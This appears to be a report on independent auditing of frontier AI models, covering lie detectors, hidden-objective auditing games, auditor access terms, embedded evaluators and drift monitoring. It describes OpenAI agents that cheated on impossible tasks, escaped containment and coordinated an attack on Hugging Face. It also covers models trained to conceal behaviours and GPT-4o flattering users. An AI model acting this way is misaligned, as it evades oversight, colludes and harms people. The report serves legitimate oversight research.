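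| What the probe received | 100 transcripts | 1,000 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply text | 69.8% | 82.9% | 86.3% |
| Text and word probabilities | 72.7% | 87.1% | 90.4% |
| Those and the hidden layer nearest the output | 92.4% | 97.4% | 98.1% |
| Those and five deeper layers | 94.1% | 98.8% | 99.3% |

With access to a single hidden layer, 100 transcripts gave better results than 3,000 did without it. Deeper layers added little, and with 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 3.5 points.

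The results behind this average differ greatly between models. On Mistral, 3,000 transcripts with word probabilities scored 88.3%, better than the 84.9% from 100 transcripts with the hidden layer. On Qwen, the 3,000 transcripts with word probabilities scored 88.4%, well below the 98.3% from 100 transcripts with the hidden layer. If a regulator based an access rule on Qwen alone, the rule could be badly wrong for Mistral.

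The scores also fell sharply on other kinds of lie, with the average dropping from 99% to 67% for probes with full access and the most transcripts. In one new kind, a model answered questions about weapons differently from usual because the user had stated a harmful purpose. On these lies, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 49% and 47% with full access, no better than guessing, and 57% and 56% with only text and probabilities. With the extra information, the probes may have learned to recognise models that had been told to lie rather than lying itself. An auditor who validates a lie detector on one kind of deception shouldn't assume it works on another.

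### Searching for a planted flaw

Auditors in those experiments are told what to look for, but real auditors often don't know. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025) describes an "auditing game" in which four teams investigated a language model without being told what hidden objective it had been given.

| Teams | Access | Found the objective? |
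|---|---|---|
| Three | Weights and training data | Yes, all three |
| One | Queries through an interface | No |

The game showed that people can uncover a hidden objective when they have deep access, but it is much weaker evidence that they need such access. If access had made no difference and one of the four teams had failed at random, there would have been a one-in-four chance that it was the team that could only query the model. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so the result can't show which mattered more.

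In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger search with an AI agent as the auditor. They trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and to avoid admitting it. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeded if any was right.

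With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write many varied passages for the target to continue. It did not need access to the target's internals. White-box tools helped on some models. They raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. On models that had learned from example conversations, success rose only from 33.5% to 34.4%. A tool that pushed the target's activations towards honesty lowered overall success to 22.3%.

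Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes used a tool too little, failed to separate useful evidence from noise, or failed to turn evidence into a correct guess. Access is therefore less useful to an auditor who lacks the skill to use it, and expert human teams might gain more from the same tools. Auditors still need more than a public chat window to use the best tool, which requires an interface that lets them supply raw text for the model to continue.

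*How to train your model organism* (2026) helps explain when querying a model is enough to audit it. The researchers planted biases in clinical models and had an AI agent look for them. All three white-box tools helped the agent find biases about race, but one made it worse at finding biases about age. Black-box audits tended to do better on models that stated the bias more often in their written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79). These audits may therefore work less well on newer models if their written reasoning reveals less.

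### What small models and planted flaws can tell us

The general fairness result should carry over to larger models because it follows from what the auditor is measuring, but the exact numbers are unlikely to. The classifiers had only five inputs and three small hidden layers, and the probe learned from more than a thousand similar models whose true gaps the researchers knew. No one has a comparable set of GPT-6 versions with known faults. The probes are also only one way to audit, so a better method might achieve more with the same resources.

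The lie-detection experiment is closer to practice because it used real language models, but these were smaller and older than today's frontier models, and they were instructed to tell most of the lies. A frontier model that deceives someone without being told to might leave different traces, which the probe might not recognise.

When researchers plant a flaw in a model, they can check the auditor's answer. But how they plant it affects how easy it is to find, as the gap between AuditBench's two training methods shows. The auditor also knows that there is something to find, whereas a real model may have several faults or none. A fault that developed over months of ordinary training may also be spread more thinly than one added in a short fine-tuning run. These experiments are therefore most useful for comparing tools, and auditors can't use them to estimate how likely an audit is to have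 missed a fault when it finds nothing in a frontier model.

### Giving access without giving away the model

An auditor can analyse a model's internals without taking a copy of it. Casper and colleagues describe an interface that runs white-box analyses on the developer's computers and returns only the results. Auditors can also get full access to a mock model, write their tests on it, and submit them to run on the real one. A third option is for auditors to work in a secure room at the developer's offices. There is precedent for this in nuclear inspection, where the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors who visit sites in person.

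An audit can leak information about a model even when the weights stay on the developer's computers. Some combinations of weights and activations would let an auditor reconstruct the model, and output probabilities can reveal details of its size and design. Developers need to check what each permitted analysis could reveal.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, map the risks for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts and rated how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. These are some of their high ratings, with safeguards they propose for such risks:

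| Access | Risks rated high | Possible safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | Ways round its safety controls | Time-limited testing and agreed rules for disclosing findings |
| Reading weights and activations | Theft and accidental exposure | Secure enclaves (isolated, protected hardware) and environments that block exports |
| Changing weights or safety controls | Tampering, misuse and access that continues after the audit | Isolated fine-tuning and logins that expire automatically |
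| Training data | Copying the developer's methods and accidental exposure | Approval only for data the auditor needs |
| Computing infrastructure | Stolen logins and access that continues after the audit | Hardware security keys and logins that expire automatically |

Hurel and colleagues consider permission to change the weights the riskiest kind of access overall, but their list of safeguards has no separate entry for tampering. A developer could avoid much of the risk of tampering by letting auditors fine-tune an isolated copy and deleting it afterwards, so that no change could reach customers.

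The ratings are expert judgements, not measured rates of harm. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical, and many of their real examples didn't involve auditors. Google funded the work, which covers only closed models.

### How strong are the developers' objections?

Developers have good reason to worry about copies of the weights, because they can't recall a model once it has leaked. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Auditors who work for several companies could also carry valuable knowledge from one to another, even without copying any files.

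Audits take staff time and may delay a release. Charnock and colleagues add that a model may change so much during a 20-day evaluation that the auditors test something quite different from what the developer releases. Giving auditors access to logs may also expose customers' private conversations.

These objections justify safeguards more than refusing access. Employees already handle the same secrets, and Casper and colleagues argue that employees may be more likely than auditors to take know-how to a competitor, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another. The case for refusal is strongest when auditors want copies of the weights, which they seldom need if they can run their analyses on the developer's computers. It is much weaker when they want to read activations through a controlled interface or documents on site.

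But a secure arrangement can still give auditors too little access. After OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment in 2026 and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three researchers from the nonprofit evaluator METR spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the investigation covered seven questions agreed in advance, and the researchers couldn't query the main model involved. Incident records can help investigators establish what happened, but they need to run the model to find out whether it would do the same again.

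## Making an audit independent and its report usable

The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach worked under terms they had agreed with OpenAI beforehand. Such terms can matter as much as technical access. If the software company hires an auditor to check only whether its coding agent deletes files outside the project folder, the auditor could do this well and never find out that the agent sends passwords to strangers. Customers who read that the agent had passed an independent audit would probably assume the auditor had checked for both.

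### What to settle before an audit

In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company for a time with access to its internal systems. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations then signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Its five conditions are also a useful checklist for other audits.

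| Condition | What to settle in writing |
|---|---|
| Independence | The developer doesn't own or govern the evaluator, has no other significant business with it, and pays nothing that depends on the findings. The evaluator has full editorial control and discloses conflicts of interest. |
| Several viewpoints | More than one organisation takes part, and evaluators can report where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff. |
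| Transparency | Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the board. The developer gets limited time to request redactions, and only for listed reasons. |
| Protection from retaliation | The developer won't sue over an unflattering finding, and the evaluator's funding doesn't depend on pleasing it. |
| Access | Evaluators see what senior staff doing similar risk assessments would see, apart from customers' sensitive data, and can talk to relevant staff one to one. |

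The listed reasons for redaction include "critical interests" in intellectual property. A developer could remove a lot of evidence for that reason and still claim to have met the condition.

The letter has less on who chooses the questions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors define their own measures and criteria instead of only validating the company's, and that they be free to change the scope as problems emerge. The software company could still propose starting with file deletion, as long as the auditor could add passwords to the scope after reading the agent's logs.

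Keeping payment from influencing an audit is harder. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, some decline, and no payment depends on the results. Even so, an assessor that needs its contract renewed has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also call for cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors.

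Some evaluators refuse fees. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR runs on donations and takes no compensation for its evaluations, although companies give it free use of their models. Refusing fees removes one source of pressure, but METR still depends on companies for access.

The terms under which assessors can publish have changed quickly. The contract excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025 required assessors to get written approval before publishing. They also made the contract's terms confidential, so an assessor might have been unable to tell readers what restrictions it had worked under.

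An auditor should never give up the right to disclose the limits on an audit. Readers can allow for a narrow scope or a missing document if they know about it, and a developer can usually let the auditor say that something was withheld without revealing what it was.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Auditors also need a common scale for reporting levels of assurance. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which range from time-limited audits of single systems to continuous verification.

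| Level | Access and reliance on the company | What auditors can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Limited time and access, with heavy reliance on information from the company | Mainly whether a particular system has certain properties | The peak of current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | How well the company manages risks as a whole | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
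| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems and processes, with few assumptions taken on trust | Company-wide conclusions that deserve more confidence, though some deception remains possible | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Continuous verification that would withstand deception | That the company isn't deceiving the auditors about anything important | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues regard the top two levels as beyond current technology and organisations. To rule out deception, auditors would have to know that a company's logs were complete, which linked hashes can't prove, and that it wasn't training another model on undisclosed computers. The paper calls for research and trials to make these levels feasible and affordable, and for many more qualified auditors.

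The levels work best for broad audits. An investigator who spends months on one question might reach a well-supported answer without learning enough about the rest of the company to meet AAL-2. The paper's contributors include staff of Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, which would probably get more work if companies adopted its advice.

### Six days on the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI ran experiments with tens of thousands of agents it had meant to isolate from one another. *METR Probes Six-Day Hugging Face Incident Investigation* (Reed, 2026) reports that many of them received impossible tasks and looked for a way to cheat through Artifactory, a store of software packages. They then used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a several-day attack on Hugging Face. Thousands of agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem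 is getting harder* (2026).

Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated seven agreed questions at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days. They couldn't query the main model involved, but OpenAI gave them more than 1,000 unredacted transcripts. METR took no payment. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) states that, apart from the redactions noted there, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

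A thousand transcripts is a lot for three people to analyse in six days, but it covers only a small part of what the agents did. If there were 30,000 agents and the transcripts were a random sample, a behaviour that appeared in none of them could still have occurred in about 0.3% of the agents, or about 90. Transcripts chosen for their relevance to the attack would be better evidence of how it unfolded but worse evidence of how common such behaviour was.

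The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July and concentrated on the last week. Reed notes that it left out earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

METR has since set out what a full investigation of such an incident would cover. The Decoder reports that investigators would establish which models took part, what safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed and whether they deceived people or colluded. They would then try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower first investigation could give the public basic facts sooner. The six-day visit is an example of such a narrower investigation.

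Another strength of the report is how much evidence it contains. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, believes that a careful reader can interpret what happened about as well as she can. The team described its methods in an appendix but did not publish its prompts or code. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Companies could then learn from one another's practices, independent scientists could join the debate, and everyone could see which evaluators were competent and which were too friendly to the companies.

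She also thinks it is premature to talk about "auditing" AI companies on the risk of losing control of AI. Companies' claims about this risk are mostly too vague to verify, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. She would rather have investigators produce new evidence, as scientists do, than check existing claims. Her argument is persuasive for the largest risks, but many narrower claims are already precise enough to audit. An auditor can check whether a company tests every new version of its coding agent, or whether a monitor covers all the agents it is supposed to.

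### METR's assessment inside Anthropic

METR couldn't publish most of its best evidence for its next large report, which concerns how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's development of new AI. METR worked on the report from 12 August to 29 October 2026 with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed Anthropic staff about 15 times and took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

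METR had unusually deep access. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it received, which includes measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used for each, scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR neither asked for nor got a chance to try the unreleased models itself.

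METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3, and its team was not unanimous. The estimate is a ratio:

acceleration = current rate of improvement / earlier rate of improvement

An unusually slow earlier period would raise this ratio even if current progress were normal. For example, if a model's score now rises by 20 points a year, the ratio is 2 when the earlier rate was 10 points a year and about 1.4 when it was 14.

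The main published evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts scores from different benchmarks on one scale. Scores on this index have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa explains that this range accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The estimate was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

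METR also guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. This is a subjective judgement, and Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on it.

Readers can't see much of what led METR to these conclusions. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing items include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR added that the public must therefore rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

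Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the information could help other developers go faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that they made the report harder to check. The argument has some force, because people who worry about the pace of AI development would not want the report to speed up Anthropic's competitors. But a second independent evaluator or a government body could read the full version without publishing it. Brundage and colleagues recommend sharing full reports with boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators. METR was able to disclose that the redactions were important, which helps readers more than if the same material had been cut without notice.

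The assessment also produced information that outsiders could hardly have got otherwise. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic had put the effect of AI on its research at less than a factor of two. In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two, but it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. In a separate paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

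### OpenAI's four pilots

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The company announced its first four arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the scopes of three of them, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fourth.

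| Organisation | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions in training, tests or internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing the models' internals | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some published |
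| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including failures its tests may have missed | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access; a second assessment, of monitoring, is planned |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks from early December, unpaid, with staff approved by OpenAI |

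These organisations will have access that outside testers rarely get. Transluce will be able to read the raw reasoning of several models, including at least one for internal use only, along with transcripts from past training and documents that set out OpenAI's safety arguments. It can request more access and will report which requests OpenAI granted or refused. Transluce says this is not employee-level access.

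The publication terms are better than those of 2025 but still restrictive. OpenAI can't block Apollo's findings just because they are unfavourable, but it can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence. Apollo can explain how this affects its conclusions. Transluce can't publish anything about internal-only models, which are the models outsiders know least about. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get Transluce's full report, and Transluce can take disputes to that committee.

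The rule about conversations with staff could matter most in practice. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was down for a week. Apollo may publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule gives OpenAI considerable control over information that staff know but nobody has recorded, though company lawyers might reasonably want protection against office rumours.

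In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics say the pilots fall far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the four seem to have real permission to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's evaluators, they must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would discourage anyone who wanted to raise a concern quietly.

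OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. The Forum had published its conditions two months earlier, which weakens the first point. Those conditions are not an official standard, but they included candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

Goodfire's arrangement is the furthest from an audit. Mowshowitz considers it close to contract work, and he cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had thought about buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may help OpenAI a lot, but outsiders shouldn't consider it as independent a check as the other three.

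### Whether evaluators should work inside companies

Supporters of embedded evaluators argue that outsiders otherwise arrive too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that external evaluators have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Some of the worst problems may arise earlier, while a company is training a model or using it internally. The Hugging Face breach, for example, came out of OpenAI's internal experiments. An evaluator working inside a company can also check its procedures, including whether the company's monitors cover every agent.

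Besides METR's work at Anthropic, a three-week exercise inside OpenAI provides some evidence for this. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's internal agents. People who could only query a finished model would have had little chance of finding them. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its live systems, though METR has not verified this.

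Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic has given six METR staff employee-like access, and it can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto a report. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

The comparison with bank examiners supports close and continuous contact, but examiners have more power than METR. They work for the state, and a bank can't dismiss them because it dislikes their findings. They mostly report in confidence to a regulator that can order changes. METR can't order changes, so much of its influence comes from what it can tell the public, which makes redactions a bigger problem than they are in banking.

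A company that grants access voluntarily can also reduce it partway through an audit. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check before METR had reached a conclusion. Anthropic could also decline individual requests for information. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. Other evaluators may withhold criticism to protect their own access, and readers would have no way of knowing.

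Independence is also at risk when evaluators share an office with a company's staff for months, because they may come to like the staff, adopt their assumptions, or hope to join the company. One member of METR's team at Anthropic had discussed a job with the company, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague with no such conflict review that person's work. That was the right response, but few people have the necessary skills, and AI companies can pay them very well. Cooling-off periods and regularly moving evaluators between companies would reduce the risk.

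The teams are also small for the size of the job. METR's work at Anthropic amounted to about 28 weeks of one person's time, and the Hugging Face visit to at most 18 days. Apollo's pilot is much larger, at about two person-years. A small team can answer one well-chosen question but can't monitor a whole company, though people may wrongly assume that it does.

These are reasons to strengthen embedded evaluation rather than abandon it. Evaluators who stayed outside would have avoided some of the social pressure, but they would have missed the private estimate of research speed and the weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. The most useful change would be to give evaluators a right of access that a company could not withdraw when it disliked the results. AI Evaluator Forum signatories want embedded evaluations to add to public disclosure and access for other researchers, not replace them. That seems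 right, particularly since some signatories lead evaluation organisations and would benefit if companies relied on embedding alone.

### How to grade an audit report

Readers of an audit report should first separate its conclusion from the evidence for it. METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found that the report didn't adequately support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report's evidence. It changed its view because of its own later tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field.

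Someone who read only that METR agreed with Anthropic would have missed all of this. METR published its original review alongside an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and it recommends reading the original. Readers should look for the original version of any report, because a corrected one may no longer show how good the company's reasoning was.

A report's claims can also deserve quite different grades. These are reasonable grades for METR's assessment at Anthropic:

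| Claim | What readers can check | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on Anthropic's index have risen faster since October 2025 | The method and the results under other assumptions | Good for the direction, fair for the size |
| Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks | Some of the evidence, but not most of the best of it | Fair, for readers who trust METR's judgement |
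| AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration | Little, since this is a subjective estimate | Weak |
| Anthropic's split of computing power between capabilities and safety | Nothing, because the company dropped the check | No finding |

The next thing to look for is a statement of limits. A good one lists what the auditors asked for and didn't get, what the developer redacted, and which conclusions depended on the missing material. Without such a statement, readers can't tell whether the auditors had full access or had agreed not to mention the gaps. METR's disclosure of redactions makes its report more trustworthy, even though the redactions weaken it.

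Readers should then compare the scope with the headline. The Hugging Face investigation deserves a high grade for explaining how the agents behaved during the attack, because readers can examine much of the evidence, but a low grade as a guide to whether OpenAI had fixed the cause, which was a much bigger question. Similarly, METR's access at Anthropic resembles AAL-2 in some ways, but METR was studying the speed of research and did not audit the company's safety practices as a whole.

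A record of publishing unwelcome findings is better evidence that auditors would report bad news than a statement of independence is. METR has disagreed with Anthropic in public and still got more access, which is encouraging, but Anthropic's tolerance may not last, and other companies may not share it.

Most buyers will see much less detail, such as a brochure line saying that an independent firm has audited the product. If the vendor of the clinic's summariser makes this claim, the clinic should ask for the full report and the contract terms that affected it, and ask exactly which version the auditor examined. If the vendor refuses, the clinic should treat the claim as advertising and run its own test on a few hundred notes.

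## Detecting changes in a deployed model

If a clinic tests its summariser on a few hundred notes in March, the result describes the service as it was in March. The vendor can later change the model behind the product without changing the product's name. Customers see only the replies, and a few odd ones are weak evidence of a change because a model's replies vary anyway.

### What can change behind a product name

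A deployed model may change because its developer has trained new weights. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in less than a year, all under the same name. A provider can also rewrite the hidden instructions sent with each request, without changing the weights.

Other changes save money. A provider can quantize a model, storing its weights with less numerical precision to make it cheaper to run. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) also lists sending requests to a smaller model at busy times, limiting reasoning, dropping earlier parts of a conversation and reusing stored answers to similar questions. A provider could do any of these without users seeing it, but the list is not evidence of how many providers do.

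Some changes in a deployed model's behavior are accidental, since a provider may run the same weights on several kinds of chip with different software. Many providers offer dated model versions, whose weights normally stay the same, but a faulty server can still make their answers worse.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

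The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before releasing an update to GPT-4o, OpenAI ran its usual test sets, and the results were generally good. It also gave the updated model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial was unlikely to expose sycophancy, because people often like being flattered. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release an update measured it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the good results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

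Users quickly noticed the model's sycophancy. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model supported delusions and destructive ideas, and concern among AI experts and former executives. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see the problem in early usage and feedback. It changed the model's hidden instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

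OpenAI expected the change to be subtle, so it didn't proactively announce it. Its release notes also gave too little detail. A company that had assessed ChatGPT for its staff in March would have had little reason to test it again on 25 April.

### Claude's faults of August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping faults in the software and servers that ran Claude.

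| Fault | When | What it affected |
|---|---|---|
| The system sent ordinary requests to servers set up for very long inputs | From 5 August; fix deployed on 4 September | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Misconfigured servers sometimes picked words that made no sense in context, such as Thai in an English answer | 25 August to 2 September | Some requests to Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 |
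| New code exposed a compiler bug that could discard the most likely next word | From late August; withdrawn on 4 and 12 September | Haiku 3.5, and possibly some of Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |

The third fault had been present for months, but a workaround that engineers added for a related problem in December 2024 happened to hide it. They removed the workaround in August 2025 because they thought they had fixed the cause.

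Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. On 29 August, a routine change to how it distributed requests across servers caused many more requests to go to the wrong servers. Complaints jumped that day, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with the change. About 30% of the people using Claude Code had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), marks the problem as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault.

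Anthropic's tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and could still finish a test task correctly. The company also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. The first fault was hard to find because it affected so few requests. If a tester had sent 500 requests while 0.8% were being misrouted, about four would have reached the wrong servers. Even if all four had failed, the score would have dropped by less than one percentage point.

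Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. The symptoms differed between platforms, and the misrouting barely affected customers who used Claude through Google's cloud service. A test on one platform is therefore weak evidence about another. Anthropic has since promised to run quality tests continuously on the live service.

### Telling a change in behaviour from a loss of ability

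An earlier dispute shows how a repeated test can mislead. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. In the first version of their study, accuracy on questions about whether a number was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%. Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

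Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, replied that the study had mistaken changed behaviour for lost capability. Every number in the test was prime. When they tried composite numbers, they found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite", so neither was working out whether a number was prime. The June version had also begun to put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running as delivered. The study had not checked whether the code itself was correct.

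The change could still cause harm, despite the points made in the reply. A company whose software ran GPT-4's code automatically would have had a broken product in June. But the remedy was to strip out the formatting marks, which is much easier than finding a more capable model. A repeated test should therefore include questions whose correct answers differ, and should score format separately from substance.

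### Building a repeated check

To check whether its chat service still answers questions about fees correctly, the bank can write a fixed set of questions, keep them private, and save every reply with its date, model version and settings. The test should always supply the same fee documents, or a new price list will look like a change in the model. If another model grades the answers, the bank should occasionally have it regrade old replies, because scores may change when the grader changes.

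Small falls take a lot of questions to detect. If the bank uses different questions in each of two runs, each run needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent questions, where p₁ and p₂ are the true rates of correct answers before and after. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size. For a fall from 90% to 87%, n is about 1,770.

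A paired comparison, with the same questions in both runs, needs fewer. If d is the share of questions on which one run is right and the other wrong, the requirement becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [d − (p₁ − p₂)²] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The bank needs about 430 questions if the runs disagree on 5% of them, and about 780 if the model is erratic and the runs disagree on 9%.

The bank also needs a rule for when to act. If it tests every day at the 5% level, it will get about 18 false alarms a year (365 × 0.05) even if the model never changes, and staff will soon ignore them. It could wait for two alarms in a row, which would reduce the number to about one a year if the daily errors were independent. The errors won't be independent if every run is compared with one unusually lucky first run, so the baseline should be an average of several runs.

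Sequential methods do better by accumulating evidence from day to day. One of the oldest, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, keeps a running total:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + (b − xₜ)/σ − 0.5)

Here b is the baseline score, xₜ is today's score and σ is the usual day-to-day standard deviation. The total rises after a bad day and falls after an ordinary one, but never below zero. If the bank raises an alarm when the total passes 5, about one run in 930 will give a false alarm, according to standard tables, or one every two and a half years. With 100 questions a day and a baseline of 90%, σ is at most about three points. A lasting fall of three points would set off the alarm after about ten days, although no single day's test could reliably detect it. A fall of 12 points would usually set it off on the second day.

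Another approach limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. The bank starts with the number 1, multiplies it by 1.3 for every wrong answer (0.13/0.10) and by 0.967 for every right one (0.87/0.90), and raises an alarm if it reaches 20. If the service is still right 90% of the time and the questions are independent, the number doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however long the bank keeps testing. If accuracy has already fallen to 87% when the test begins, the number reaches 20 after about 650 questions on average. But if the service runs well for a long time first, the number becomes so small that it takes a long time to reach 20 after accuracy falls. CUSUM is therefore better suited to a service that may run well for a year before it changes.

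Neither method would have detected the GPT-4o update if the bank's questions were only about fees. The bank would also have needed questions in which a customer proposes something foolish and hopes for approval.

### Testing whether two services run the same model

A score can stay the same while the model changes. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, propose comparing the replies themselves. The tester sends the same prompts many times to a trusted reference and to the service in question. If both run the same model, a reply from one should resemble a reply from the other as closely as two replies from the same source resemble each other. The measure of the difference is

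MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(w, w′)] − 2E[k(y, w)]

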